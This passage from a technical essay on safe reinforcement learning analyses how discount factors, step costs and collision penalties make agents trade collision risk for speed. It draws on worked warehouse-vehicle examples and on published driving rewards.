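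Pan and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two Bellman equations with the same amount of training. One used only a 1 at the goal and a 0 in the forbidden region. The other, their own version, used margins that vary outside the goal. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Environment | 0/1 signal | Varying margins |
|---|---|---|
| Safety HalfCheetah | 43.9% | 79.9% |
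| Safety Hopper | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| PointGoal | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | 47.1% | 87.6% |

Both equations included a discount, so the difference does not come from setting γ = 1. The agents were also minimizing a running cost, which probably made the difference larger, since an agent that rarely succeeds can lower its cost by staying near the start.

### Discount factors just below 1

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, some discount factor γ below 1 is enough to pick out a policy with the highest reach-avoid probability. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove the general result in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. Each policy's expected return from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' returns is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite environment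 also has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and one of these is always optimal. Their ranking from any given state therefore stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

Above that value, the order no longer changes. As γ approaches 1, the expected return from the goal bonus approaches the reach-avoid probability, so the policy with the highest return for γ just below 1 also has the highest probability of success. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold the Blackwell discount factor. Discounting with γ between this threshold and 1 has an advantage over γ = 1, because among policies with the same chance of success, the agent prefers the one that arrives sooner on average and so no longer waits forever.

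In the two-route example we can calculate the threshold directly. With no penalty or step cost, the short route has an expected return of (1 − p)γ¹⁰ and the long route has γ³⁰. The long route wins if

$$\gamma^{30} > (1-p)\,\gamma^{10}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > (1-p)^{1/20}$$

γ must exceed about 0.9974 for a collision risk of p = 5%, and about 0.99995 for p = 0.1%. The common choice of 0.99 is too low in both cases. The gap between the threshold and 1 is roughly p divided by the 20 extra steps, so a smaller risk or a longer detour pushes the threshold closer to 1.

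A designer who wants to choose γ this way needs to know how small the relevant risks are, and reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody knows that in advance. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) derive values of γ that are guaranteed to be high enough. They use the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and note that no bound exists without such data. For the two routes, the denominator matters because it limits how small a nonzero p can be. If every probability is a multiple of 1/1,000, p is either zero or at least 0.1%, but without such a limit it could be arbitrarily small. In a continuous state space, where there are infinitely many policies, the thresholds can come arbitrarily close to 1, so there may be no γ below 1 that is high enough.

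Even a modest number of states can require a discount factor very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples in which 1/(1 − γ) must grow like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so every three additional states double it. Those examples concern Markov decision processes in general, but reach-avoid tasks can behave similarly. If a collision on the short route takes ten unlucky coin flips in a row, p is about 0.1%, and each further flip adds one state and halves p.

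A high discount factor also slows learning. For some sample-based methods, the worst-case bound on computation grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99995 increases 1/(1 − γ) from 100 to 20,000, and its cube by a factor of eight million. Practical algorithms may do much better than the bound, but at γ = 0.99995 most of the computational benefit of discounting is gone.

A discounted return can similarly certify that a policy meets the threshold version of the task. With a bonus of 1 at the goal and γ below 1, the expected return can't exceed the reach-avoid probability, so an expected return of 0.95 guarantees at least a 95% chance of success. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that if a policy's probability strictly exceeds the required level, some γ below 1 is high enough to certify it. The same γ may be too low for a longer task. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds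 on step 300 has a return of only about 0.05. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the return by the average of γ^T over successful runs, but they have to estimate that average, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

Every finite environment has a sufficient γ below 1, but no single γ below 1 is sufficient for every environment, because a small enough p always gives the short route the higher discounted return. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a stronger result that also covers rewards with a finite memory of the run. It shows that no procedure that is given the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities, can turn every reachability task into a discounted reward whose optimal policies are always optimal for the task.

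## Collisions that do not end the run

The exact rewards in the previous section work only if the state includes whether a collision has happened. In many training setups, the agent hits an obstacle, loses some reward and carries on, and its later states don't show that it hit anything.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle hits someone on step 5 of the short route, keeps driving and reaches the dock on step 10. Without a step cost, this run has a return of γ¹⁰R − γ⁵C. In general, a run with one collision on step k and an arrival on step T has a positive return whenever

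$$C < \gamma^{T-k} R$$

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and C = 0.5, the return is about 0.43. A run with a collision therefore has a higher return than staying parked, as it did for the vehicle that clipped a shelf.

If a collision doesn't end the run, the agent receives the penalty but can still earn the goal bonus, which it would lose if the run ended. In Hao's reward for a robot arm, the goal bonus is as large as the total penalty for 25 steps inside a pillar, ignoring discounting and the dense terms.

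Some standard benchmarks also let runs continue after a collision. In the original version of PointGoal1, a Safety Gym navigation task, hitting a hazard does not end the run, so every run lasts 1,000 steps. *ROSARL* (2023) compares this version with a harder one in which the first hit ends the run. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 1,000-step runs in the related Safety Gymnasium benchmark and limits the accumulated cost to 25. If each step in a hazard costs 1, a policy that spends 25 steps in hazards on every run meets this limit. That may be acceptable for merely undesirable regions, but the policy could still have a reach-avoid probability of zero.

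### An example that no penalty can fix

It seems that a large enough penalty should solve the problem. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give a small example in which it doesn't. The agent chooses once between two actions:

- Action a₁ takes it through a bad state, b₁, for one step and then to the goal.
- Action a₂ takes it through a harmless state to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the agent slips into another bad state, b₂, and stays there forever.

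The task is to reach the goal without hitting a bad state. Action a₁ never succeeds and a₂ succeeds with probability 1 − p, so a₂ is better for every p below 1.

Now let the agent receive 1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step in a bad state. The expected returns are

$$G(a_1) = \gamma^2 - \gamma r, \qquad G(a_2) = (1-p)\gamma^2 - p\,r\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = (1-p)\gamma^2 - \frac{p\,\gamma\, r}{1-\gamma}$$

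Setting G(a₂) > G(a₁), dividing by γ and collecting the terms in r gives

$$r\left(1 - \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right) > \gamma p$$

Littman and colleagues use γ = 0.8, which turns the condition into r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

| Slip probability p | Penalty needed for a₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.053 |
| 0.10 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no positive penalty works |

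The penalty fails because the return adds up discounted visits to bad states, while success at the task depends only on whether there were any. Getting stuck in b₂ incurs the same penalty as 1/(1 − γ) = 5 visits at once. If p is 0.2, the expected penalty from the slip therefore equals the penalty for the certain single visit under a₁. If p is higher, the slip's expected penalty is larger, and raising the penalty per visit only makes a₂ look worse.

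At p = 0.3, only values of r below −0.48 favor a₂. The "penalty" is then a reward for being in a bad state, and a₂ is favored because a stuck agent receives that reward forever. Littman and colleagues mention this solution in a footnote and dismiss it as rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

Raising γ toward 1 helped when collisions ended the run, but it is harmful here. A positive penalty can satisfy the condition only if the slip probability p is below 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, no positive penalty works once p reaches 1%. Lowering γ to 0.5 would solve the case p = 0.3 with any penalty above 0.375, but the designer would need some idea of p to choose that γ.

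Littman and colleagues admit that the example is "perhaps a bit contrived", but they report seeing the same phenomenon in large and natural state spaces.

### Does any reward function work?

Littman and colleagues conclude that, for p = 0.3, "it has become impossible to find a reward function" that makes the desired behavior optimal. Their calculation supports a narrower claim because it assumes that both bad states have the same penalty and that harmless states have zero reward.

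Changing the reward for harmless states does not help much. A negative reward per step makes a₂ worse, since a stuck agent receives it forever. A positive reward n for each step into a harmless state does favor a₂, the only action that passes through one. But if p is at least 0.2 and the penalty isn't negative, n must be greater than 0.2. With n that large, an agent that can wander among harmless states forever collects more reward by wandering than by going to the goal, so the reward would fail in any environment that allows such wandering. The conclusion therefore holds for rewards based on the label of the state the agent enters, if they also have to work in other environments.

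The claim does not hold for Markov rewards in general. Suppose the designer applies a penalty r in b₁ but not in b₂. Action a₁ then returns γ² − γr and a₂ returns (1 − p)γ², so a₂ is better whenever r > γp. A penalty of 0.8 works for every p below 1 because it cancels the discounted bonus. No penalty is needed in b₂ because an agent that gets stuck there already misses the bonus.

To write this reward, the designer has to know that b₁ leads on to the goal and b₂ doesn't. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* makes a related distinction between rewards tied to a particular set of states and "abstract" rewards, which are based on labels and can therefore be reused in other environments. Both b₁ and b₂ have the label "bad". They differ in where they lead, which depends on transition probabilities that a reinforcement learner normally doesn't know. In a real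 warehouse, the designer would have to find every obstacle that a vehicle could hit and then drive away from, and repeat the work whenever someone moved a shelf.

### Remembering the collision

The extra bit mentioned in the previous section is a general repair. Call it m, with m = 0 until the agent first enters the forbidden region and m = 1 from then on. If the goal is absorbing, the reward is

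$$r = \mathbf{1}[s' \in g \text{ and } m' = 0]$$

where m′ is the value of the bit after the step. In the example, a₁ now returns 0 and a₂ returns (1 − p)γ², so a₂ is better for every p below 1 and every positive γ. The reward is label-based again, because updating the bit only requires knowing whether the new state is forbidden. It is also Markov, but in the enlarged state (s, m) instead of s alone.

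Littman and colleagues describe their version as issuing a penalty only on the first encounter with a bad state. Taken literally, this rule still requires a penalty that depends on the environment. If the agent can still collect the bonus after a collision, a single penalty C makes a₂ better only if C > γp/(1 − p), so C must exceed 0.34 for p = 0.3 and 7.2 for p = 0.9. Their formal construction removes this dependence by withholding the bonus after a collision.

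The bit is a simple case of a reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and determines which rewards apply. In one example, an office robot must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee. A delivery from the second state earns 1 and ends the run, while breaking a decoration in either state ends it with no reward. The same step into the office can therefore earn different amounts before and after the robot picks up the coffee. A reward machine can't count events without limit, but a reach-avoid task only requires it to distinguish zero collisions from one or more.

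If the run ends at the first collision, the bit is unnecessary because the agent never acts with m = 1. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) takes this approach and treats entry into an unsafe state as an irreversible failure.

Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, study a task in which the agent may still succeed after a collision, but the probability of ever having one must stay below a limit. They use a five-state example to show that the best action can depend on whether the agent has already collided. From the middle state, a path through a forbidden state always reaches the goal, while the alternative sometimes fails. An agent that has already been in the forbidden region should always take the forbidden path, because another collision doesn't change the probability of ever having one. The limit allows an agent that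 starts in the middle state to take that path at most half the time. A policy based only on the current state must use the same action probabilities for both agents, so it reaches the goal less often overall.

Ávila and Junca also simulated 500 runs of an object crossing a grid in the wind. The object steered around obstacles until it first hit one, then stopped avoiding them because further hits did not affect the constraint. This is optimal for the problem as stated, but it would be alarming in a warehouse vehicle that had just hit someone. The reward with m has the same problem. Once "not b until g" is false, nothing the agent does can make it true again, so the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid a second person. If the vehicle can keep moving after a collision, the designer has to specify what it should do next, for example by rewarding it for stopping. Ending the simulated run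 at a collision makes this unnecessary during training, but the real vehicle then needs a separate rule that stops it.

### An "until" operator that can expire

Littman and colleagues build the memory into a task language called geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL). Its "until" operator has a random deadline. At each step before success or failure, the operator expires with a fixed probability μ. (Their paper also uses μ for the probability of continuing in one example, but the rules for "until" use it for expiry.) A designer writes "not b until g" with a value for μ, and the software turns the formula into a small process that runs alongside the environment. After each step:

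- If the agent is at the goal, it receives 1 and the run ends in success.
- If the agent is in a bad state, the run ends in failure.
- Otherwise, the run ends in failure with probability μ and continues with probability 1 − μ.

The second rule solves the earlier example, because a₁ fails as soon as the agent enters b₁. Littman and colleagues write that maximizing the formula leads to a₁ whatever the value of p, but they appear to mean a₂, since they say earlier that a₁ has no chance of success.

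More complex tasks need more memory. In one grid world, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. Adding the memory this task needs increases the number of states from 25 to 98.

The random deadline makes learning possible. Suppose two actions keep the agent in a good state, one with certainty and the other with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step. If the task is to stay there forever, the first action always succeeds and the second eventually fails. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish such actions reliably if the chance of leaving may be arbitrarily small. With a deadline that usually arrives within a few hundred steps, both actions succeed almost every time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*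 that the same difficulty affects tasks as simple as eventually reaching a goal.

But the deadline also changes the task. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) classifies GLTL as only "LTL-like" for this reason. To succeed on step T, the agent has to get through T − 1 earlier steps without the operator expiring. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore

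$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-\mu)^{T-1}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\big]$$

This is the expected return, divided by γ, from a goal bonus of 1 with discount factor γ = 1 − μ. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies tend to favor finishing quickly.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use an explicit discount instead of a random deadline. In their logic, "eventually g" has a value of λⁿ if the goal first comes true at position n, where λ is a discount factor below 1. They criticize GLTL because its meaning is unclear when one temporal operator contains another. "Not b until g" has only one temporal operator, so it avoids this problem, but both logics still favor early arrival.

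GLTL's memory of collisions works in any environment, but a fixed μ has the same limitation as a fixed discount factor. With μ = 0.01, the vehicle takes the short route to the dock unless the collision risk on that route exceeds about 18%.

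## How discounting and step costs trade collision risk for speed

Ending the run at every collision stops an agent from driving through an obstacle and then collecting the goal bonus. But if the reward includes a discount or a step cost, the agent will still risk collisions to save time.

### A discounted goal bonus

With a bonus of 1 at the goal and no other rewards, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\big]$$

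This is the reach-avoid probability with a lower weight on later successes. The earlier comparison of the two routes to the dock, solved for p instead of γ, shows that the vehicle takes the short route whenever

$$p < 1 - \gamma^{20} = 1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18.2\%$$

At p = 10%, for example, the short route has an expected return of 0.81 and the long one has 0.74. A vehicle that maximizes expected return therefore takes the short route, and hits someone on one trip in ten to save 20 steps.

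We can also read γ as the chance of surviving each step, as with the random deadline in Littman and colleagues' task language. With γ = 0.99, the vehicle has an 18.2% chance of breaking down during the long route's 20 extra steps, so a 10% risk of collision looks safer. This calculation would be right if the vehicle broke down about once every hundred steps. But designers often choose 0.99 because it makes learning easier, and the vehicle then acts to avoid a breakdown risk that doesn't exist.

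The accepted risk grows with the length of the detour:

| Extra steps on the safe route | Risk accepted at γ = 0.99 | Risk accepted at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

These figures depend on the number of steps, and step length varies widely. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings of ten driving papers, most of which use γ = 0.99. A step lasts 33 milliseconds in one paper and two seconds in another. At γ = 0.99, a one-second delay would reduce the value of a goal bonus by 26% in the first setup and 0.5% in the second.

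### An undiscounted step cost

Setting γ = 1 and charging for each step leads to a similar trade. Let the goal bonus be R = 10, the collision penalty C = 100 and the step cost c = 0.1. A success on the short route returns 10 − 1 = 9, a collision on step 5 returns −100.5, and the long route returns 10 − 3 = 7. The vehicle takes the short route when

$$9(1-p) - 100.5\,p > 7, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{2}{109.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

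The numerator is the return lost to the 20 extra steps, and the denominator is the difference in return between a success and a collision on the short route. At the break-even risk, the vehicle has one collision in about 55 trips and saves 20 steps on each trip, so one collision is equivalent to 1,095 steps under this reward.

If the safe route is long enough, the agent prefers a certain collision. A success that takes more than 1,105 steps returns less than −100.5, which is the return for crashing on step 5. The discounted bonus never makes a certain collision preferable, because γ^T stays above zero. Weihing and Eivazi's robot arm did learn such a solution, colliding at once to escape further penalties.

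A time limit prevents this failure. If runs last at most 1,000 steps, every success returns more than every timeout, and every timeout returns more than every collision. But the limit doesn't change the calculation for the two routes, so the vehicle still takes the short route at a 1% risk. A designer who looked only at the order of the returns might wrongly conclude that the reward puts enough weight on avoiding collisions.

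### Ranking runs and ranking gambles

The same problem arises for any discounted reward with fixed values for success, collision and time. Suppose the agent receives u at each of the times 0, 1, …, T − 1 while the run continues. At time T the run ends, and the agent receives g for a success or f for a collision. With γ below 1, the rewards before the end add up to u(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). If we write U = u/(1 − γ), the returns are

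$$G_{\text{success}} = U + \gamma^T (g - U), \qquad G_{\text{collision}} = U + \gamma^T (f - U)$$

A run that never ends returns U.

If the designer chooses g > U > f, every success returns more than U and every collision returns less, so even a success after 1,000 steps returns more than any collision. A harmless stall falls between the two. Faster successes return more than slower ones, and later collisions return more than earlier ones. Most people would accept this ranking of single runs.

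Now take u = 0, g = 1, f = −1 and γ = 0.99. A fast success on the short route returns 0.90, a slow success on the long route returns 0.74 and a collision on step 5 returns −0.95. These are in the right order, but the vehicle has to compare a certain slow success with a gamble between a fast success and a collision. If the collision risk is 5%, the gamble has an expected return of 0.81 and the vehicle takes it. In general, it takes the gamble when

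$$p < \frac{G_{\text{fast}} - G_{\text{slow}}}{G_{\text{fast}} - G_{\text{collision}}}$$

which is about 8.9% here. An average depends on the distances between returns as well as on their order. If a faster success is worth even slightly more than a slower one, the numerator is positive and there is some collision risk that the agent will accept. Increasing the collision penalty makes this risk smaller, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

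If the designer removes time from the returns of both successes and collisions, the reward no longer distinguishes between them. The term with γ^T disappears for successes only when g = U, and for collisions only when f = U. When both hold, every run returns U.

Setting u = g = 0 and f = −1 removes the effect of time from successes but not from collisions. Every success returns 0, and a collision on step k returns −γ^k. The vehicle now takes the long route to the dock for every p above zero. However, parking forever also returns 0, so docking earns no more than staying put. The reward also favors late collisions over early ones. A 10% collision risk on step 5 has an expected return of −0.095, and a 12% risk on step 50 has an expected return of −0.073, so the vehicle takes the larger risk.

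When γ = 1 and u = 0, returns do not depend on time, even if g and f differ. This is why the exact reward described earlier needs both an undiscounted sum and no step cost.

Knox and colleagues describe the same conflict in general terms using the continuity axiom from utility theory. If a person ranks three outcomes as bad, middling and good, there must be some probability at which the person is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the other two. Someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of collision to turn a slow success into a fast one violates this axiom. No method of scoring runs and averaging the scores can represent that person's preferences over all such gambles.

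The trade-off disappears in a deterministic environment, where discounting only makes the agent choose the quickest safe route. From a given starting state, each deterministic policy produces a single run. Ranking these policies is therefore the same as ranking their runs, and g > U > f is enough to make the best policy succeed wherever success is possible. A policy that chooses at random can't do better, because its expected return is an average over runs and can't exceed the return of the best one.

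### Planning with dead ends

Research on automated planning frames the same trade-off in terms of costs. The planner usually minimizes the expected cost of reaching a goal, and it needs a rule for runs that enter a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld distinguish two situations in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*.

In one example, a music fan remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a regular flight with a layover is much cheaper but might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight is the rational choice. In this model, a dead end has a finite penalty D, and the planner minimizes expected cost including that penalty.

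The other situation is an ascent of Mount Everest. If the climbers assign death an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost, because every plan carries some risk of death. The planner therefore maximizes the probability of success first, then compares costs only among the plans that achieve that maximum. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* uses the same order of priorities, which it calls "Min-Cost given Max-Prob".

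A finite penalty has an odd side effect. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon$$

so this state is worse than a dead end, although the agent could still succeed from it. Raising D doesn't help, because the difference is always ε. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay D whenever continuing would cost at least as much. In the concert example, giving up means staying home. A robot that can end its run only by crashing has no such harmless option.

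They also give a small example of how a finite penalty can make a risky action score as well as a safe one. The risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. The safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the dead-end penalty D is 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie, although the safe one succeeds twice as often. With any smaller penalty, the agent prefers the risky action.

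Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a threshold above which the finite penalty D selects the same policies as the infinite one, but they know of no principled way to choose D. They found it easy to guess a good value by inspecting the problem. A penalty of 500 worked on all 21 of their test problems, and the planner ran at least ten times faster than when it maximized the probability of success first. But they had complete descriptions of these problems, which designers who use reinforcement learning often lack.

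### Limiting the trade with GUBS

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, argue that a small increase in risk is acceptable if it saves a large cost. In their example, a person wants to cross a river above a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 meters away is completely safe. The person could also walk part of the way and swim, and walking farther lowers the risk of drifting over the waterfall. Under a rule that gives the probability of a safe crossing strict priority over cost, they must walk all the way to the bridge, however small the risk of swimming becomes.

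They then ask how to limit this exchange. GUBS, short for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantic", gives each run the score

$$\text{score} = u(\text{total cost}) + K\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]$$

Here u is a function that falls as the cost rises but stays between two fixed limits, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the distance between the limits, every success scores higher than every failure. Freire and Delgado point out that such a ranking of single runs doesn't settle how to rank policies, so they prove a separate result for policies. If the limits are 0 and 1, a policy with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

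$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K}{K+1}$$

With K above 89, for example, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time always beats one that succeeds 89% of the time, even if the first policy's cost is a thousand times as high. The bound holds in every environment.

We can apply this to the two routes by setting u to 0.99^T for a success on step T and to 0 for a collision. With K = 0, this is the discounted goal bonus. Larger values of K reduce the accepted risk:

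| K | Risk accepted to save 20 steps | Upper limit for any detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 89 | 0.18% | 1.1% |

The last column shows the main improvement of GUBS over plain discounting. A discounted success is worth almost nothing if it comes late enough, so the agent will accept almost any risk to avoid a very long detour. Under GUBS, a success keeps the value K however late it comes. But no value of K makes the accepted risk zero, and Freire and Delgado acknowledge that none reproduces the highest-probability rule in every environment.

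The best policy under GUBS also depends on the cost so far. Suppose the vehicle has already taken 200 steps on other errands when it reaches the choice between the routes. With K = 1, it accepts a risk of only 2.0% to save 20 steps, compared with 8.6% at the start of a run. The function u has flattened by then, so 20 more steps hardly lower the score, while a collision still loses K. Freire and Delgado handle this by adding the accumulated cost to the state. The reward for a step is the change in u, plus K on arrival. The score is then an ordinary sum of Markov rewards, but the planner has many more states to consider. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* treats the dependence on past costs as a drawback of GUBS.

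In Freire and Delgado's simulations of the river, setting K = 1 gave success probabilities above 96% at all three strengths of current, although the theorem guarantees only 50%. In the strongest current, GUBS had a lower probability of success than a plain penalty or discount at the same expected cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the curved shape of u, and a flatter curve narrowed the gap.

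Crispino, Silva and Delgado (2023), in *GUBS criterion*, continue this work and present GUBS as a way to make arbitrary trade-offs between cost and the probability of success. In a related thesis, *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm*, Crispino (2023) found that heuristic search for GUBS can be worthwhile in very large problems or when a good estimate of the remaining cost is available. Otherwise, simple value iteration can work better.

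### Exchange rates in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues calculated how much collision risk the rewards in published driving research permit. They reviewed 19 papers, studied 10 in detail and could do the calculation for 9. For each reward, they estimated the undiscounted returns of three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

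In seven of the nine cases, the crash had a higher return than staying parked. The main cause was usually a reward for speed or progress. For example, the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point per meter and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometer route earned 501 points, while a parked car earned none. One of the seven rewards came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

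The two remaining rewards penalize each time step and penalize collisions more heavily. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections with a bonus of 1, a collision penalty of 10 and a penalty of 0.01 for each 0.2-second step. LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds, used a penalty of 0.1 for each 0.1-second step, a small penalty for accelerating, and a collision penalty that grew with the square of the speed.

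| | Isele and colleagues | LeTS-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Return for success | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Return for a crash halfway | −10.1 | about −2,342 |
| Return for staying parked | −1 | −120 |
| Success rate at which driving and parking tie | 83.5% | 96.2% |
| Distance per collision at that rate | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print a different crash return for LeTS-Drive, but their final figures match the reward they describe.)

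For comparison, they estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable. Many of the inputs are rough, including the assumed route lengths and speeds, but only enormous errors would change the conclusion.

The step cost explains part of the result for Isele and colleagues' reward. Without it, a parked car would receive a return of 0 instead of −1, and the distance per collision at the break-even point would rise from 0.11 to 0.21 kilometers. Each second of delay lowers the return by 0.05, and a collision lowers it by about 10.9 compared with a success, so an agent that optimizes this reward would accept one collision for every 218 seconds saved.

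Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a high collision penalty can make an agent stop driving while it is still learning. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. That would let the designer separate what helps training from what the task requires.

These rewards date from 2017 to 2020, and later reviews have mostly classified reward terms without calculating such rates. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers add the terms. They also note that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other terms. Apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, they found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward.

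Recent work also uses low penalties. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these final rewards and give a parked car 0, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked until the risk of hitting a pedestrian reaches 62.5%. Including the paper's rewards for speed and progress would raise that threshold, and any separate limit on risk would lower it. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the bonus for arriving is 1 and the collision penalty is 0.75. The run continues after a collision, so a car that hits another and then arrives still has a positive undiscounted return.

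In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated vehicles on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They gave each vehicle a random collision penalty weight between 0 and 1 and included it in the network's input, so that one network could learn to drive both carefully and carelessly. In 49% of the collisions between vehicles late in training, at least one of the two had a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% expected if the weight made no difference.

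This supports the idea that the size of the penalty affects how much risk an agent takes, but the collision weight also determined whether a crash ended the run. Vehicles with a weight below 0.5 could continue after a crash. The effect of the weight may also level off. Vehicles with a low weight for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the rate stayed the same. Sisask and colleagues suspect that a vehicle gains little from hitting the edge, so even a modest penalty discourages it.

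### Chosen and accidental rates

Every delivery carries some risk, so a warehouse that accepted none would have to stop its vehicles. Knox and colleagues agree that a reward may trade one real goal against another, and they suggest expressing all such goals in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60.

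A designer can use the same method to check a reward. Suppose each step lasts one second, the vehicle's time is worth $60 an hour and an average collision costs $50,000. A collision then costs as much as three million steps. With a step cost of 0.1, the penalty should be about 300,000, and the vehicle would take the short route only if the risk were below about 1 in 150,000. With the earlier example's penalty of 100, a collision costs only as much as 1,095 steps, or about $18. Nobody would choose that figure deliberately, but it is hard to notice when the reward contains only the numbers 10, 100 and 0.1.

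Designers rarely calculate how much collision risk an agent will accept to save time. Of the research groups that Knox and colleagues contacted, all eight that described their reward design had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This can produce a sensible policy in the test environment, but the designer still doesn't know how much risk the agent will accept when it meets a longer detour.

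The threshold version of the task is a more direct alternative. In *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013), for example, the user specifies the largest acceptable probability of failure. The user may still choose badly, but the number has a clear meaning and other people can object to it. This matters when the risk falls on someone else. Freire and Delgado's swimmer risks their own life to save time, whereas the warehouse saves time by endangering people who cross the vehicle's path.

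Changing the length of a time step can show whether the designer chose the exchange rate between collision risk and time. Halving the step means the long route to the dock takes 40 more steps than the short one instead of 20. A designer who had chosen the rate would raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.995 and halve any step cost, so the vehicle would accept the same risks as before. If γ stays at 0.99 because that is the default, and the goal bonus is the only reward, the risk the vehicle accepts to take the short route rises from 18% to 33%.

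## Why no single collision penalty works everywhere

Raising the collision penalty lowers the risk that the vehicle accepts to save time, so a designer might hope to find one penalty that is large enough for every warehouse. The two routes to the dock show how large it has to be. With a goal bonus of 1, γ = 0.99 and no step cost, the long route has the higher expected return when

$$\gamma^{30} > (1-p)\gamma^{10} - p\,\gamma^{5}C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C > \frac{(1-p)\gamma^{10}-\gamma^{30}}{p\,\gamma^{5}} \approx \frac{0.173}{p} - 0.95$$

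The right-hand side is the break-even penalty. It is about 2.5 times the goal bonus when the collision risk p is 5%, 16.4 times at 1% and 172 times at 0.1%. It grows roughly like 1/p because the 20 extra steps reduce the return by the same amount whatever the risk is, while the penalty is multiplied by p in the expected return.

### Penalties that stop the vehicle

Now suppose that building work closes the long route. The vehicle can take the short route or stay parked, which has a return of 0. A parked vehicle never reaches the dock, so going has the higher reach-avoid probability for every p below 1. The proxy reward favors going only if

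$$(1-p)\gamma^{10} > p\,\gamma^{5}C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C < \gamma^{5}\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At p = 5%, any penalty above about 18 makes parking optimal, although going succeeds 95% of the time.

| Collision risk on the short route | Penalty above which the vehicle takes the long route | Penalty above which it parks if there is no long route |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 18 |
| 1% | 16.4 | 94 |
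| 0.1% | 172 | 950 |

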